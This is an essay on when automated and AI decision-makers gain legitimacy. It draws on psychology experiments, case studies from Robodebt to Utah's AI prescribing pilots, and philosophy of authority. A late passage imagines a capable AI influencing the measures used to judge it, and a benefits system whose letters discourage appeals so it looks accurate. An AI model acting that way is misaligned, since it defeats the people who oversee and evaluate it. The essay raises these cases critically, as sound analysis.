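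The difference in the aerogel experiment was small, at 0.25 standard deviations, and it may not be real. Wu (2025), in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)*, repeated the experiment with 396 people and found a difference of 0.10, with a 95% interval (−0.10 to 0.30) that includes both zero and the original result. A study of this size would fail to detect a true effect of 0.25 about three times in ten, so Wu's result doesn't settle whether the difference is real.

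### Making peace with the unavoidable

People may also come to approve of an arrangement because they are stuck with it. System justification theory, which the psychologist John Jost and colleagues developed, holds that people want to believe the system they live under is legitimate and adjust their opinions to match. Psychologists call this adjustment rationalisation, and it differs from resignation because people come to approve of the system rather than just put up with it.

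Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, looked for rationalisation around the day a change took effect. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* gives the details of the three studies:

- **Plastic bottles.** Laurin questioned 29 San Francisco residents the day before the city banned plastic water bottles and 50 in the following week. The later group was more favourable to the ban.
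- **Smoking.** Ontario banned smoking in public parks and on restaurant patios. Laurin surveyed 127 smokers two days before the ban and 121 two days after it. The later group played down how much they had smoked in those places.
- **Donald Trump.** A panel of 621 Americans gave their views of Trump in December 2016, just before the inauguration in January 2017 and within three days after it. After the inauguration, they were nearly twice as likely to report more positive attitudes as more negative ones.

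The bottle study compared two small, different groups of people, so the later group may have favored the ban more from the start. The Trump study is stronger because it followed the same people. The improvement appeared even among those who disapproved of Trump's performance at the inauguration and said they had learned nothing new. But all three studies ended within about a week of the change, and they measured attitudes and memories, not whether anyone felt a duty to obey.

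Laurin thinks that people rationalise a situation when it feels psychologically real. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, this means they see it as certain, inescapable and already part of their lives. The size of the shift in opinion varies. Support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court's decision in *Roe v. Wade*, but the Court's decision on same-sex marriage moved opinion less.

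Whether people accept an imposed rule seems to depend a great deal on how certain it is. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012), 258 Americans read about the dangers of using a phone while driving. Some then read that the government would definitely ban it, and others read that legislators might still vote the ban down. Compared with people who read nothing about a ban, those who thought the ban was certain said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them, and those who thought the ban might fail said it mattered more, even when they had read that the chance of failure was quite small. Neither reaction appeared when the ban was in India.

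An earlier experiment on speed limits, with 76 students, found the same pattern, mainly among those who drove often. Its groups were small, and one of the two main differences narrowly missed statistical significance. Laurin and colleagues also expect that people would not rationalise some measures even if they were certain to take effect, such as a sudden announcement by an American government that it would arrange all marriages.

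System justification theory has a mixed record. It predicted that people at the bottom of a society would sometimes defend it more than people at the top, because they have more discomfort to explain away. *Do the Disadvantaged Legitimize the Social System?* (Brandt, 2013) tested this on survey answers from more than 150,000 people in the United States and around the world, and found that the average effect was usually close to zero or the opposite of the prediction. The theory therefore gives no good reason to expect a benefits office's claimants, who are mostly poor, to defend its AI more than better-off people would.

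Laurin and colleagues also drew on research into cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and opinions conflict. In one standard experiment, researchers get people to argue for something they do not believe and check whether they come to agree with it. *When replication fails what to conclude and not to conclude* (2024) discusses the largest multi-laboratory attempt to repeat this experiment, which failed. Laurin's studies used other methods, so the failure does not refute them, but it weakens some of the research behind them.

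### Taking other people's behaviour as approval

Other people's acceptance can make an arrangement binding for someone who dislikes it, as Walker and colleagues found in their experiments with puzzle-solving teams. In *Legitimacy as a social process*, the sociologists Cathryn Johnson, Timothy Dowd and Cecilia Ridgeway describe how that acceptance builds up from a single office or town until it covers a whole society. They divide the process into four stages:

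1. **Innovation.** People in one place try something new to deal with a problem.
2. **Local validation.** Those around them accept it, because it seems to fit values they already hold or because nobody challenges it.
3. **Diffusion.** People elsewhere adopt it, and need less persuading because it is already normal somewhere.
4. **General validation.** It becomes part of what everyone expects.

In *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations*, Tolbert and Zucker (1983) examined how civil service rules, such as hiring by examination, spread among American cities between 1880 and 1935. Where state law did not require the rules, a city's characteristics helped predict at first whether it would adopt them, but became worse predictors over time. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that early cities had adopted the rules to solve their own problems, while later ones did so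 because a proper city was now expected to have them.

Copying can make an arrangement look better tested than it is. Suppose that three benefits offices carefully test an AI tool and 97 others copy them. An official in the next town may take its use in a hundred offices as a hundred endorsements, though only three checked whether it worked. Some staff in the other 97 may dislike the tool but say nothing, and an outsider would read their silence as approval too.

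The cities in Tolbert and Zucker's study adopted rules that somebody had written down and voted on. An AI tool that gains power through habit and software updates may spread differently, because the offices that adopt it might believe they are only buying advice.

### Not judging until something goes wrong

In *An Integrative Model of Legitimacy Judgments* (2011), the management scholar Leigh Plunkett Tost argues that people sometimes make the effort to evaluate an arrangement actively, asking whether it benefits them, treats people like them with respect, and is morally right. More often they judge passively, assuming it is legitimate because it looks like what they expect or because others seem to accept it.

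In Tost's model, a passive judgment can last indefinitely unless something sets off what Tost calls a mental alarm. The trigger might be a public scandal or an experience that contradicts a person's assumptions. The person then starts to evaluate the arrangement and may change their mind.

This would explain how a power can be secure for decades and then lose its standing within weeks. But Tost was proposing a theory based on earlier research, not reporting an experiment. The model does not specify how large a shock has to be to set off an alarm, so almost any outcome would fit it, whether or not an error caused an outcry.

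Blanchar and colleagues' results suggest that people remain biased toward an arrangement even after they start to evaluate it. They would probably want better evidence for replacing it than for keeping it.

### An experiment with police algorithms

Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (*Artificial fairness?*, 2021) tested whether reading about an algorithm being used makes people more willing to accept algorithms in general. On 16 November 2020, 642 people in the United Kingdom each read one short story. In half the stories, a police sergeant decided to stop and search men who were acting suspiciously, and in the rest, an inspector decided to send extra officers to an area with a lot of crime. The officer relied either on personal knowledge and experience or on a new algorithm. The decision either worked (for example, crime in the area fell by 16%) or failed (crime did not change).

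People trusted the decision less when it came from the algorithm, with an effect size of about −0.4. The whole difference came from the story about the high-crime area, where the effect size was about −0.8. For the stop and search, people trusted the algorithm as much as the sergeant. Hobson and colleagues suggest that the British public knows about racial bias in such searches and may therefore be more open to a machine. They write in their abstract that people found the algorithm's decisions less fair, but their results show no significant difference in fairness overall.

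Everyone then answered questions about police use of algorithms in general. Those who had read about an algorithm were more supportive than those who had read about an officer's own judgment, by about 0.19 standard deviations. On a scale where the overall average is zero, support was 0.22 among people who read about an algorithm succeeding, −0.03 among those who read about one failing, and −0.09 among those who read about an officer's judgment. The evidence that support depended on whether the algorithm succeeded fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

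People trusted a particular decision less when it came from an algorithm, but reading about one made them slightly more favourable to algorithms in policing. Hobson and colleagues say this is because people who know little about a technology judge it by whatever example they have been given.

The gain in support came entirely from the stop-and-search stories. Support was −0.28 among people who had read about a sergeant searching someone on personal judgment, and about 0.10 in each of the other three groups, including people who had read about an inspector's own judgment. Another possible explanation is that reading about the sergeant lowered people's opinion of anything the police might do, and reading about an algorithm did not raise support at all.

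The experiment has other limits. The participants came from Prolific and were mostly women and mostly under 35. They read one invented story, a few months after a public outcry over an algorithm that had set school exam grades in England. An officer appeared in every version, and the questions about trust concerned that officer's decision.

The experiment also tested something narrower than Hume's idea. The stories described the technology as new, so participants could not favour it for its age and had no time to get used to it. If a report of success did make them more supportive, that was a reasonable response to learning that the algorithm worked. A test of habit would have to follow people who deal with the same system for years and compare those who learn how well it performs with those who do not.

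### Twenty years at the benefits office

Suppose the benefits office gradually reaches stage 3 without anyone authorising it. Five years later, a new director discovers that officials no longer read most files and proposes that they start reading them again.

The director's proposal is now the change, so people will expect it to meet the higher standard. An open proposal five years earlier to let the AI decide would have had to meet that standard, but the office drifted into the arrangement, so the AI never had to meet it and now benefits from it. The billboard experiment suggests that even if the evidence favoured human decisions by two to one, people might see the case as evenly balanced. This is probably the best supported of the effects that could help the AI, though Blanchar and colleagues tested it on credit hours, a councillor and billboards, not on AI.

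Rationalisation fits this version of the story less well, because Laurin's participants reacted to a change that began on a known day and drift has no such day. It would better fit a version where the legislature passes an act and the office hands its decisions to the AI on the first of April. Some claimants who had opposed the act might then feel better about it by the second week of the month. If the act scheduled another vote in two years, the phone experiment suggests that claimants would instead see the matter as still open and might value a human decision more than before. This prediction rests on two small experiments about driving.

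Meanwhile, other offices hear that the queue has got shorter and buy the same system. The vendor lists them as customers in its brochures. Auditors begin to ask any office that still relies on officials why it is so slow. Inside each office, a new recruit sees everyone around her accept the AI's answers and concludes that this is how the job is done. Sociologists have good evidence of such patterns among cities (Tolbert and Zucker) and in small groups (Walker and colleagues), but these studies concern human rules and human teammates.

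On Tost's account, most claimants will not be judging the AI, because their letters look the same as before. If the system then wrongly refuses everyone in one block of flats and a newspaper reports it, thousands of people will ask for the first time what has been deciding their claims.

How people respond to the AI's refusals may depend on how they came to accept its role. Rationalisation and passive judgment can't both explain the same person's acceptance at once, because people rationalise an arrangement they have noticed and dislike, while passive judgment requires that they haven't thought much about it. A claimant who rationalised the AI's role years ago already has arguments for it, and may dismiss the refusals as a rare mistake. Someone who never thought about it has no such arguments, and if the AI refused her claim, she will start judging it from that experience.

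## Which automated decision-makers have people accepted, and which have they refused?

Australia and the Netherlands have both run real versions of the imaginary benefits office, and both governments later compensated the people they had wronged. Over roughly the same years, tennis players let cameras replace line judges with little protest. To understand the difference, we can ask who authorised each system, whether anyone asked the people affected, whether humans could override it and did, whether a person could tell that a decision against her was wrong, and what followed. Most of these systems, including the Australian one, which did little more than division, are far simpler than today's AI.

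### Line calls in tennis and baseball

In a quarter-final at the 2004 US Open, officials made several wrong calls against Serena Williams, and television viewers could see the mistakes on replay. From 2006, the professional tours let players challenge calls using Hawk-Eye, which reconstructs the ball's path from several cameras. Officials still made the first call, and Hawk-Eye decided any challenge. Players won roughly three in ten challenges.

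Tennis fully automated line calling in steps. The men's tour tried it at a small event in 2017. In 2020 the US Open used it on all but its two main courts, to limit the number of people on site during the pandemic. In 2023 the men's tour decided that all its tournaments would use it from 2025. Wimbledon also dropped its roughly 300 line judges in 2025, after 147 years. A body with the power to set the rules approved every step. Players elect representatives to the men's tour's board, but the line judges had no such vote.

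The human override mostly disappeared as tennis automated its line calls. Where the machine makes every call, players can no longer challenge, and the umpire steps in only if the system fails. At Wimbledon in July 2025, staff switched off part of the system by mistake during a match between Sonay Kartal and Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova. Kartal hit a shot well out on Pavlyuchenkova's game point, but the system made no call. The umpire ordered the players to replay the point, and Pavlyuchenkova lost the game, though she won the match. The club apologised and responded to the mistake by changing the system so that its operators could no longer switch off the tracking by hand.

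Errors by the machine itself are harder to spot. On grass or a hard court, players rarely have anything better to check the reconstruction against, but on clay the ball leaves a mark. At the Madrid Open in 2025, Alexander Zverev thought a mark showed the system had got a call wrong, and he photographed it with his phone. The umpire warned him for unsportsmanlike conduct, and the call stood.

Baseball adopted the same company's technology two decades later, but so far only for challenges. During four seasons of minor-league tests, officials lowered the automated strike zone because players found it taller than they expected (Michigan Public, 2025). They also tried having the machine call every pitch, but players and fans preferred challenges. The committee that approved the system in September 2025 consisted of six team owners, four players and one umpire (Field Level Media, *MLB approves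 ball-strike challenge system for next season*, 2025). Three of the four players voted in favour, after support from 22 of the 30 teams (Associated Press, *MLB will use robot umpires in 2026*). The league's commissioner called the players' preference a key factor in the choice (quoted in CBS Sports, *MLB robot umpires get the green light*).

*Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026) reports that baseball's automated ball-strike system overturned 54% of challenged calls during the 2026 season. Players choose which calls to challenge, so this does not mean that umpires are wrong half the time. Each reversal appears on the stadium's video boards, so spectators see a machine correct a human but almost never the other way round. Tennis crowds had watched the same thing for over a decade before the big tournaments began removing line judges. Baseball may or may not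 follow, but its players have already turned down full automation once when asked.

### Job centres in Poland

In May 2014, Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk interviewed each person and entered answers to a fixed set of questions into a computer, which assigned the profile. The profile determined what help the person could get. Those in the third profile, about a third of the total, qualified for very little. Poland had about 1.8 million registered unemployed people at the end of that year.

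Clerks could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases. Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights foundation that campaigned against the system, said this was because clerks had little time, feared trouble with their superiors and assumed the computer was objective. Only the last reason involves belief in the system. The figure may also miss some quiet resistance. The sociologists Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Marianna Zieleńska found that some clerks steered the interview so that the computer would produce the profile they thought was right, which would not be counted as an override.

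Unemployed people learned their profile, but the ministry did not explain how the computer had scored their answers, and they had no proper way to appeal. A wrong profile was also hard to recognise, because the harm was missing out on training courses and subsidies.

Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights, whose job is to look for such problems, challenged the rules before the Constitutional Tribunal. In June 2018 the Tribunal ruled that important parts of the rules, which the government had put in a ministerial regulation, belonged in an act of parliament. The system ended in 2019, about five years after it started. The Tribunal did not decide whether a computer should sort the unemployed, so parliament could have kept the system by passing a fuller law.

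### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah's AI prescribing pilots have a clearer legal basis. In 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily relax particular rules for a company. The office has to work with the agency that regulates the industry, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In January 2026 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

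Some of the state's own medical experts objected. On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed. State officials refused the next day, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that a doctor was still checking every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory. The board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, summed up the message as "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it" in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

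Doctors disagree with this system fairly often. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 720. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations and questioned the other 65 or so. The AI declined to renew the remaining 280, and doctors thought it was too cautious in 31% of the cases they assessed. If that share holds for all 280, there would be about 87 more disagreements. Doctors would then have disagreed with the AI on roughly 15% of requests, compared with the Polish clerks' 0.58%.

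Most of these disagreements were mild. When the first doctor had asked for more information, a second usually sided with the AI, so at least one of the two approved of the renewal in 97% of cases. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. The company says it can use the results to "tune the system" to approve more renewals.

The second pilot, which began in October 2026, goes further, because the AI writes first prescriptions. Bruce, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), reports that Nolla Health's system treats acne at prices starting from $4.99 a month. Human review shrinks in three stages set out in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026):

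1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before it goes out.
2. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily afterwards.
3. After that, a doctor checks a sample once a week.

This closely resembles the benefits office's move from stage 2 to stage 3 and beyond, but someone wrote down the whole sequence in advance, along with an end date of 5 October 2027, so the state cannot slide into stage 3 without noticing. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with its system's recommendations more than 96% of the time, and the system can choose only from preapproved treatments. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether the system also needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

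The patients are adults who sign up, so nobody has to accept an AI's prescription. Fierce Healthcare quotes Doctronic's co-founder as saying that repeat use is "off the charts", which suggests that customers like the service or at least find it convenient. Patients could spot some mistakes more easily than others. Someone whose acne cream burns will know within days, but a patient who should have come off a blood-pressure drug may never find out. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, no one had reported a serious safety incident with Doctronic after about three months, but the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

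The doctors' protest did not stop the first pilot, but it changed how the state handled later ones. Officials set up a joint working group with the board, removed one drug from Doctronic's list, and asked the board to help assess about 40 new proposals, according to slides from the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. Nolla consulted the board before its launch. It is too early to count Utah as a case of acceptance, because doctors were still reviewing every renewal seven months after Doctronic's launch, so the public had not yet experienced an AI that renewed prescriptions unsupervised.

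### Exam grades in the United Kingdom

When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's exams. In England, the education secretary directed the exam regulator, Ofqual, to find another way of awarding grades that would keep them in line with previous years. Teachers sent in the grade they thought each student would have achieved, and ranked the students in each subject from strongest to weakest.

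Teachers tend to be generous, so Ofqual used a statistical model to bring the grades down. For most classes, the model:

1. took the grades that earlier students at the same school had achieved in the subject over up to three years;
2. adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams;
3. gave out the resulting set of grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

The teacher's suggested grade then made no difference. A brilliant student at a school where hardly anyone had ever got the top grade was unlikely to get it. In very small classes, where past results are a poor guide, Ofqual let the teachers' grades stand. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools.

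Students received their A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August. About 39% of the grades, roughly 280,000, were lower than teachers had suggested. Students protested outside the education department, some campaigners began legal action, and members of the governing party complained. On 17 August, the government gave every student the teacher's grade if it was higher. Ministers in Scotland had already made the same reversal, restoring about 125,000 results a week after the exam authority lowered them on 4 August.

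More than 12,000 people and organisations replied to Ofqual's consultation in April, and most supported its main proposals. They were judging a principle, as participants in vignette experiments do, and no one yet knew whose grade would fall. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, later told members of parliament that the fundamental mistake was to believe the public would ever accept the approach.

The government could reverse itself so quickly partly because Ofqual already had a teacher's grade on file for every student. Switching to those grades took the government little effort at first, though universities then had to find places for thousands of extra students.

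### Benefit debts in Australia and the Netherlands

The Australian government used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The scheme divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income she had reported each fortnight.

This goes wrong for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the rest of the year, correctly reporting no income. She has earned A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The program would count A$1,000 of income for each fortnight she was on benefits and calculate that she had to repay some of them.

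Officials used to check about 20,000 such mismatches a year by hand. After the checks were automated in 2016, the government sent about 20,000 letters a week. People who disagreed had to find payslips from years earlier, and if they could not, the government kept the average.

Cabinet ministers had approved the scheme, but it was unlawful. According to a 2023 royal commission report, lawyers at the responsible department had warned in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law. From 2017, a tribunal hearing individual appeals also found debts invalid. The department did not challenge those rulings in a higher court and the tribunal did not publish them, so each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019 with help from Victoria Legal Aid, the government recalculated her debt as zero. That November, it conceded in the Federal Court that the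 debt of a second client, Deanna Amato, was unlawful. It stopped relying on averages the same month, more than three years after the automated letters began, and announced refunds in 2020.

By then Robodebt had wrongly raised about A$1.76 billion in debts against some 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, or nearly nine in ten. Some of them paid because the government took the money from their tax refunds. Anyone who looked only at payments in 2018 could have concluded that people accepted Robodebt.

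In the Netherlands, people did more of the damage. The tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and hunted for fraud afterwards. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to give each application a risk score, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the model had treated lacking Dutch nationality as a sign of risk and that officials received no explanation for a high score. Officials also followed an all-or-nothing rule, so a parent who had made a small mistake, such as a missing signature, might have to repay a whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros.

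Officials could have overruled the score at any time, because the model only chose whom to check. The courts could have softened the rule, but the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. Parents knew they were in trouble but could not see why, and many assumed that they alone had done something wrong.

The first group of about 300 families lost their benefits in 2014. The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority over their treatment in 2017, but it took a persistent lawyer, two journalists and two members of parliament to make it a national scandal. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021. The estimate at the time was about 26,000 affected parents, but the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000. Voters evidently did not reject the people in charge, since the prime minister's party came first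 in the general election two months after the resignation.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI called Diella would join the government as minister for public procurement. It had started that year as a chatbot on the state's public services website. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on tenders and make them free of corruption. The appointment had little legal basis. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so any authority it had would be his. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional.

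Diella is the opposite of drift, since a leader announced its authority before the system had exercised any. More than a year later, it seems to have kept its ministerial title but to serve as a spokesperson for procurement policy, with no demonstrated power over tenders. In November 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, from the Albanian news site 24 Orë, covered a video message in which the "virtual minister" presented a new model of centralised purchasing. But in *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated Media and Information Agency notice that was on the government's website that September, the human economy minister described AI in procurement as a goal for the autumn of the following year.

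The announcement has not obviously won people's trust either. 24 Orë, citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reported that the state agency that built Diella came under investigation for rigged tenders, the problem Diella was supposed to solve. Sula, in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026), calls the virtual minister a smokescreen. Hasanaliaj, in *Albania's AI Turn* (2026), asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. These critics' views don't show what most Albanians think. As long as Diella makes no decisions, people also have none to accept or refuse.

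### What separates the cases

| Case | Who authorised it | Were those affected asked? | Did humans override it? | Could people see an error? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | Tours and tournaments | Players, through representatives | Only if the system fails | Sometimes, on clay or on replay | Line judges replaced |
| Baseball | Owners, players and an umpire | Yes, over four seasons | No; it overrides umpires | Rarely | Still only for challenges |
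| Poland | Parliament and a ministry | Not about how scoring worked | In 0.58% of cases | Hardly ever | Ended after about 5 years by a court ruling |
| Utah | State officials, under a 2024 law | Patients opt in; the medical board was told late | In roughly 15% of renewals | Sometimes | Continuing, with more consultation |
| England's exams | Minister and regulator | Yes, in a public consultation | Schools could only appeal | At once | Reversed in 4 days after protests |
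| Robodebt | Cabinet, unlawfully | No | Rarely, before a debt went out | Yes, but hard to prove | Stopped after more than 3 years by court cases |
| Dutch benefits | Tax authority | No | They could have | The debt, but not its cause | Government fell after about 6 years |

Formal approval does not separate the accepted systems from the refused ones. Ministers approved both the exam algorithm and Robodebt. Legality still mattered a good deal, because it gave opponents grounds to challenge the systems. Legal challenges ended both Poland's profiling and Robodebt, although neither the Polish clerks nor the Australians who paid the alleged debts had managed to stop them. Robodebt fits Beetham's point well that an authority can be in trouble before anyone notices.

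Consultation predicts acceptance slightly better. Players in both sports had some say, while nobody asked the Australians or the Dutch parents. But England's regulator, Ofqual, consulted widely and still faced the fastest revolt. The baseball players had tried the system on the field before they gave their views, whereas Ofqual's respondents had only read about the model.

The possibility of a human override explains even less. Polish clerks and Dutch officials both had one. It helped few people in either country.

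The explanation that best fits these cases is that acceptance depended on what people lost and whether they could tell that others had lost it too. A player loses a point to a bad line call. The English students lost university places on the same morning, could compare their results with what their teachers had expected, and had classmates in the same position. Robodebt's victims lost money through letters sent to each of them separately, and the Dutch parents were often too ashamed to talk about their losses. In Poland, many of those who lost out would not have known it. This ordering roughly matches how long each system lasted, from four days in England to five or six years in Poland and the Netherlands. The vignette experiments fit this explanation too, since participants cared a great deal about errors and bad outcomes.

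Several other explanations fit about as well. The exam decision was cheap to reverse and had to be settled before university terms started, while refunding Robodebt meant giving up well over a billion dollars in claimed debts. The students came from every kind of family and constituency. Welfare claimants and immigrant parents have less political influence, and politicians had spent years warning voters about benefit fraud. Accuracy matters too, since Hawk-Eye was probably more accurate than the line judges it replaced, whereas Robodebt was much less accurate than the officials.

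Seven cases are too few to separate these explanations. Even if each of the five points had only two possible answers, the answers could combine in 32 ways, and the table covers seven at most. The cases also differ in country, decade, technology and what was at stake. At best they rule out simple claims, such as that people will always accept a properly authorised system, or that a human with the power to intervene is enough to protect them.

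The known cases also over-represent refusal. Suppose governments run 1,000 automated systems, of which 10 end in scandal and 990 attract no attention. If researchers hear about every scandal but only one in a hundred of the rest, they will know of 10 refused systems and about 10 accepted ones. People would seem to refuse half of all systems when the true figure is 1%. Some of the 990 would be working well, but others might resemble Robodebt in its second year, when most people were paying and the lawyers' warning was not yet public. Poland's override rate is public largely because Panoptykon kept asking the government for documents, and in most countries no group has pressed for job centres' records in this way.

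## Could AI authority be rightful without anyone's consent?

Some automated systems that attract no attention work well. Suppose one decides housing claims more accurately than officials did, though nobody voted for it. If it has a right to decide anyway, people who quietly accept it are not making a mistake, and the lack of a vote may not matter much. Philosophers disagree about whether good decisions could be enough to give it that right.

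### Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz gave the best-known argument that authority doesn't need consent. Under what he called the service conception, an authority earns its position by serving the people it directs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out the central test, the normal justification thesis. Someone normally has authority over a person if she would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by treating his instructions as binding than by working out for herself what those reasons require. For example, people already have a reason to contribute a fair share to the common good, and a good tax law helps them do so by setting the amount.

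A binding instruction replaces the person's own reasons, as with the teacher who sets homework. To see why, suppose again that the benefits office's AI tool is right on 97% of files and an official working alone is right on 94%. If she follows the tool only when she agrees with it, her answers don't change and she is still right 94% of the time. To match the tool's accuracy, she has to follow it even when she thinks it is wrong.

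Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. An AI has authority over a person on a question if she would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following its decisions than by judging for herself.
2. On some questions, people would do better by following an AI.
3. On some of those questions, deciding correctly matters more than deciding for oneself.
4. So an AI can have authority over people on those questions, even if nobody voted for it or agreed to it.

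The third premise comes from a condition Raz added. A team of government psychologists might choose better friends for a man called Alf than he would, but it could still be better for him to choose his own.

The conclusion covers fewer people than it seems to, because on Raz's view an authority binds only those who would do better by following it. A claimant who is a welfare lawyer might have no duty to obey the AI. Raz doubted that any state has all the authority it claims, but he also thought political authorities are justified largely by their ability to coordinate people. If the housing budget cannot cover every claim, someone has to decide who gets what, and even the lawyer may have reason to accept the result.

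Raz's test also compares an authority with the person's own judgment, not with other possible authorities. Most claimants would probably misjudge their own claims and would do better by following either a careful official or a good AI, so the test alone cannot determine which of the two should decide those claims.

### Is better judgment enough?

Stephen Darwall objected to the first premise with the example of a financial adviser. A client might make more money by following her adviser's instructions exactly, but the adviser has no right to demand that she do so. Raz could reply that making money is optional, so the adviser is only telling her what to do if she wants to be richer. Raz also denied that a duty to follow instructions has to be owed to whoever gives them. If he is right, an AI could have authority even if no one can owe it anything.

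Thomas Christiano's counterexample is harder to answer. George opposes the Nazis, who ask him to run a chemical weapons factory. He would be worse at it than anyone else they might appoint, so he can slow production by taking the job and following their orders. He complies better with his own reasons by obeying them, so Raz's test seems to give the Nazis authority over him. One response is that authority can exist only within a minimally just system. Nathan Adams replies that an authority must also be trustworthy and recognise the responsibility that comes with directing people.

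Software might be reliable, but it is unclear how it could take responsibility. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that a human must remain answerable for some governing decisions, however capable the AI becomes.

David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which these are. But he argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that authority does not follow from expertise: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In a 2006 Cato Unbound exchange, he said that some further principle would have to connect the two. He thinks expertise can justify authority only if all reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise, and reasonable people could doubt that, say, economists should have the last word on policy.

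The economist Bryan Caplan replied to Estlund in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". Caplan also suspected that Estlund's condition comes close to assuming democracy from the start.

A follower of Raz can say that the normal justification thesis is the missing principle. The AI would have authority because it helps people do what they already have reason to do, and its expertise matters only as a means to that. The dispute is then about whether reasonable people must be able to accept a principle before anyone uses it to rule them. Estlund thinks they must, but then he has to say who counts as reasonable. A demanding definition will itself be controversial, but a loose one will include people with such different views that they will agree on very little.

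If the benefits office's AI only added up a household's income, reasonable people would have little reason to doubt it once they had seen good test results. They could doubt it for much longer if it also decided how much rent is reasonable or which families need help most.

### Can people tell whether the AI judges better?

On Raz's account, people must also be able to know that an authority is legitimate before they are justified in following it. They don't have to understand how the authority reasons if they can check its record. Placani criticises Raz's theory on the basis of this knowability condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*.

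The benefits office could produce such a record. It could pick 500 decided claims at random, have an independent panel decide them again without seeing the AI's answers, and publish how often the panel agreed with the AI and how often it agreed with officials.

This would be much harder with a system far more capable than any human institution. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, concludes that Raz's account offers such a system the most promising route to legitimacy. But the system's decisions might change society so much that nobody could work out what would have happened without them. It might also anticipate and influence the measures people use to judge it. Legislators can compare inflation with a central bank's target, but such an AI might be the only one able to tell whether its target still measured anything people cared about.

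Much simpler systems can have a version of this problem. If the benefits office judged its AI by how few claimants appeal, a system whose letters discouraged appeals would appear more accurate.

Alex John London's comparison with medicines is one argument for relying on an AI that nobody understands. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, replies that medicine has three advantages that governments and companies using AI often lack: trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicts that he would be arrested again, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right.

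Even a better record might not justify giving up one's own judgment entirely. *Against Deference to Authority* argues that an automatic habit of obeying, which people can break when they need to, would probably lead to better results than complete deference. Suppose the office's tool gets 30 files in 1,000 wrong, and officials normally accept its answers but correct 10 absurd ones. Accuracy rises from 97% to 98%, provided they don't change any correct answers. Raz also allowed exceptions in clear cases, so the two positions may differ little in practice.

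### Are equals owed a say?

Raz's exception for personal choices, such as Alf's friendships, does not obviously cover dividing a housing budget, which affects everyone. Christiano's view of democracy suggests that a community should also make some of its decisions for itself.

People disagree about justice but still need common rules, and nobody can get the rules she wants without someone else losing out. A vote gives everyone's judgment equal weight in a way that everyone can see. Anyone who then disregards the result claims a greater right to decide than everyone else. If half a town wants to house families first and the other half wants to start with whoever has waited longest, an AI can predict the effects of each rule. But if the AI also chose the rule, it would treat the residents' judgments equally only by giving none of them any weight.

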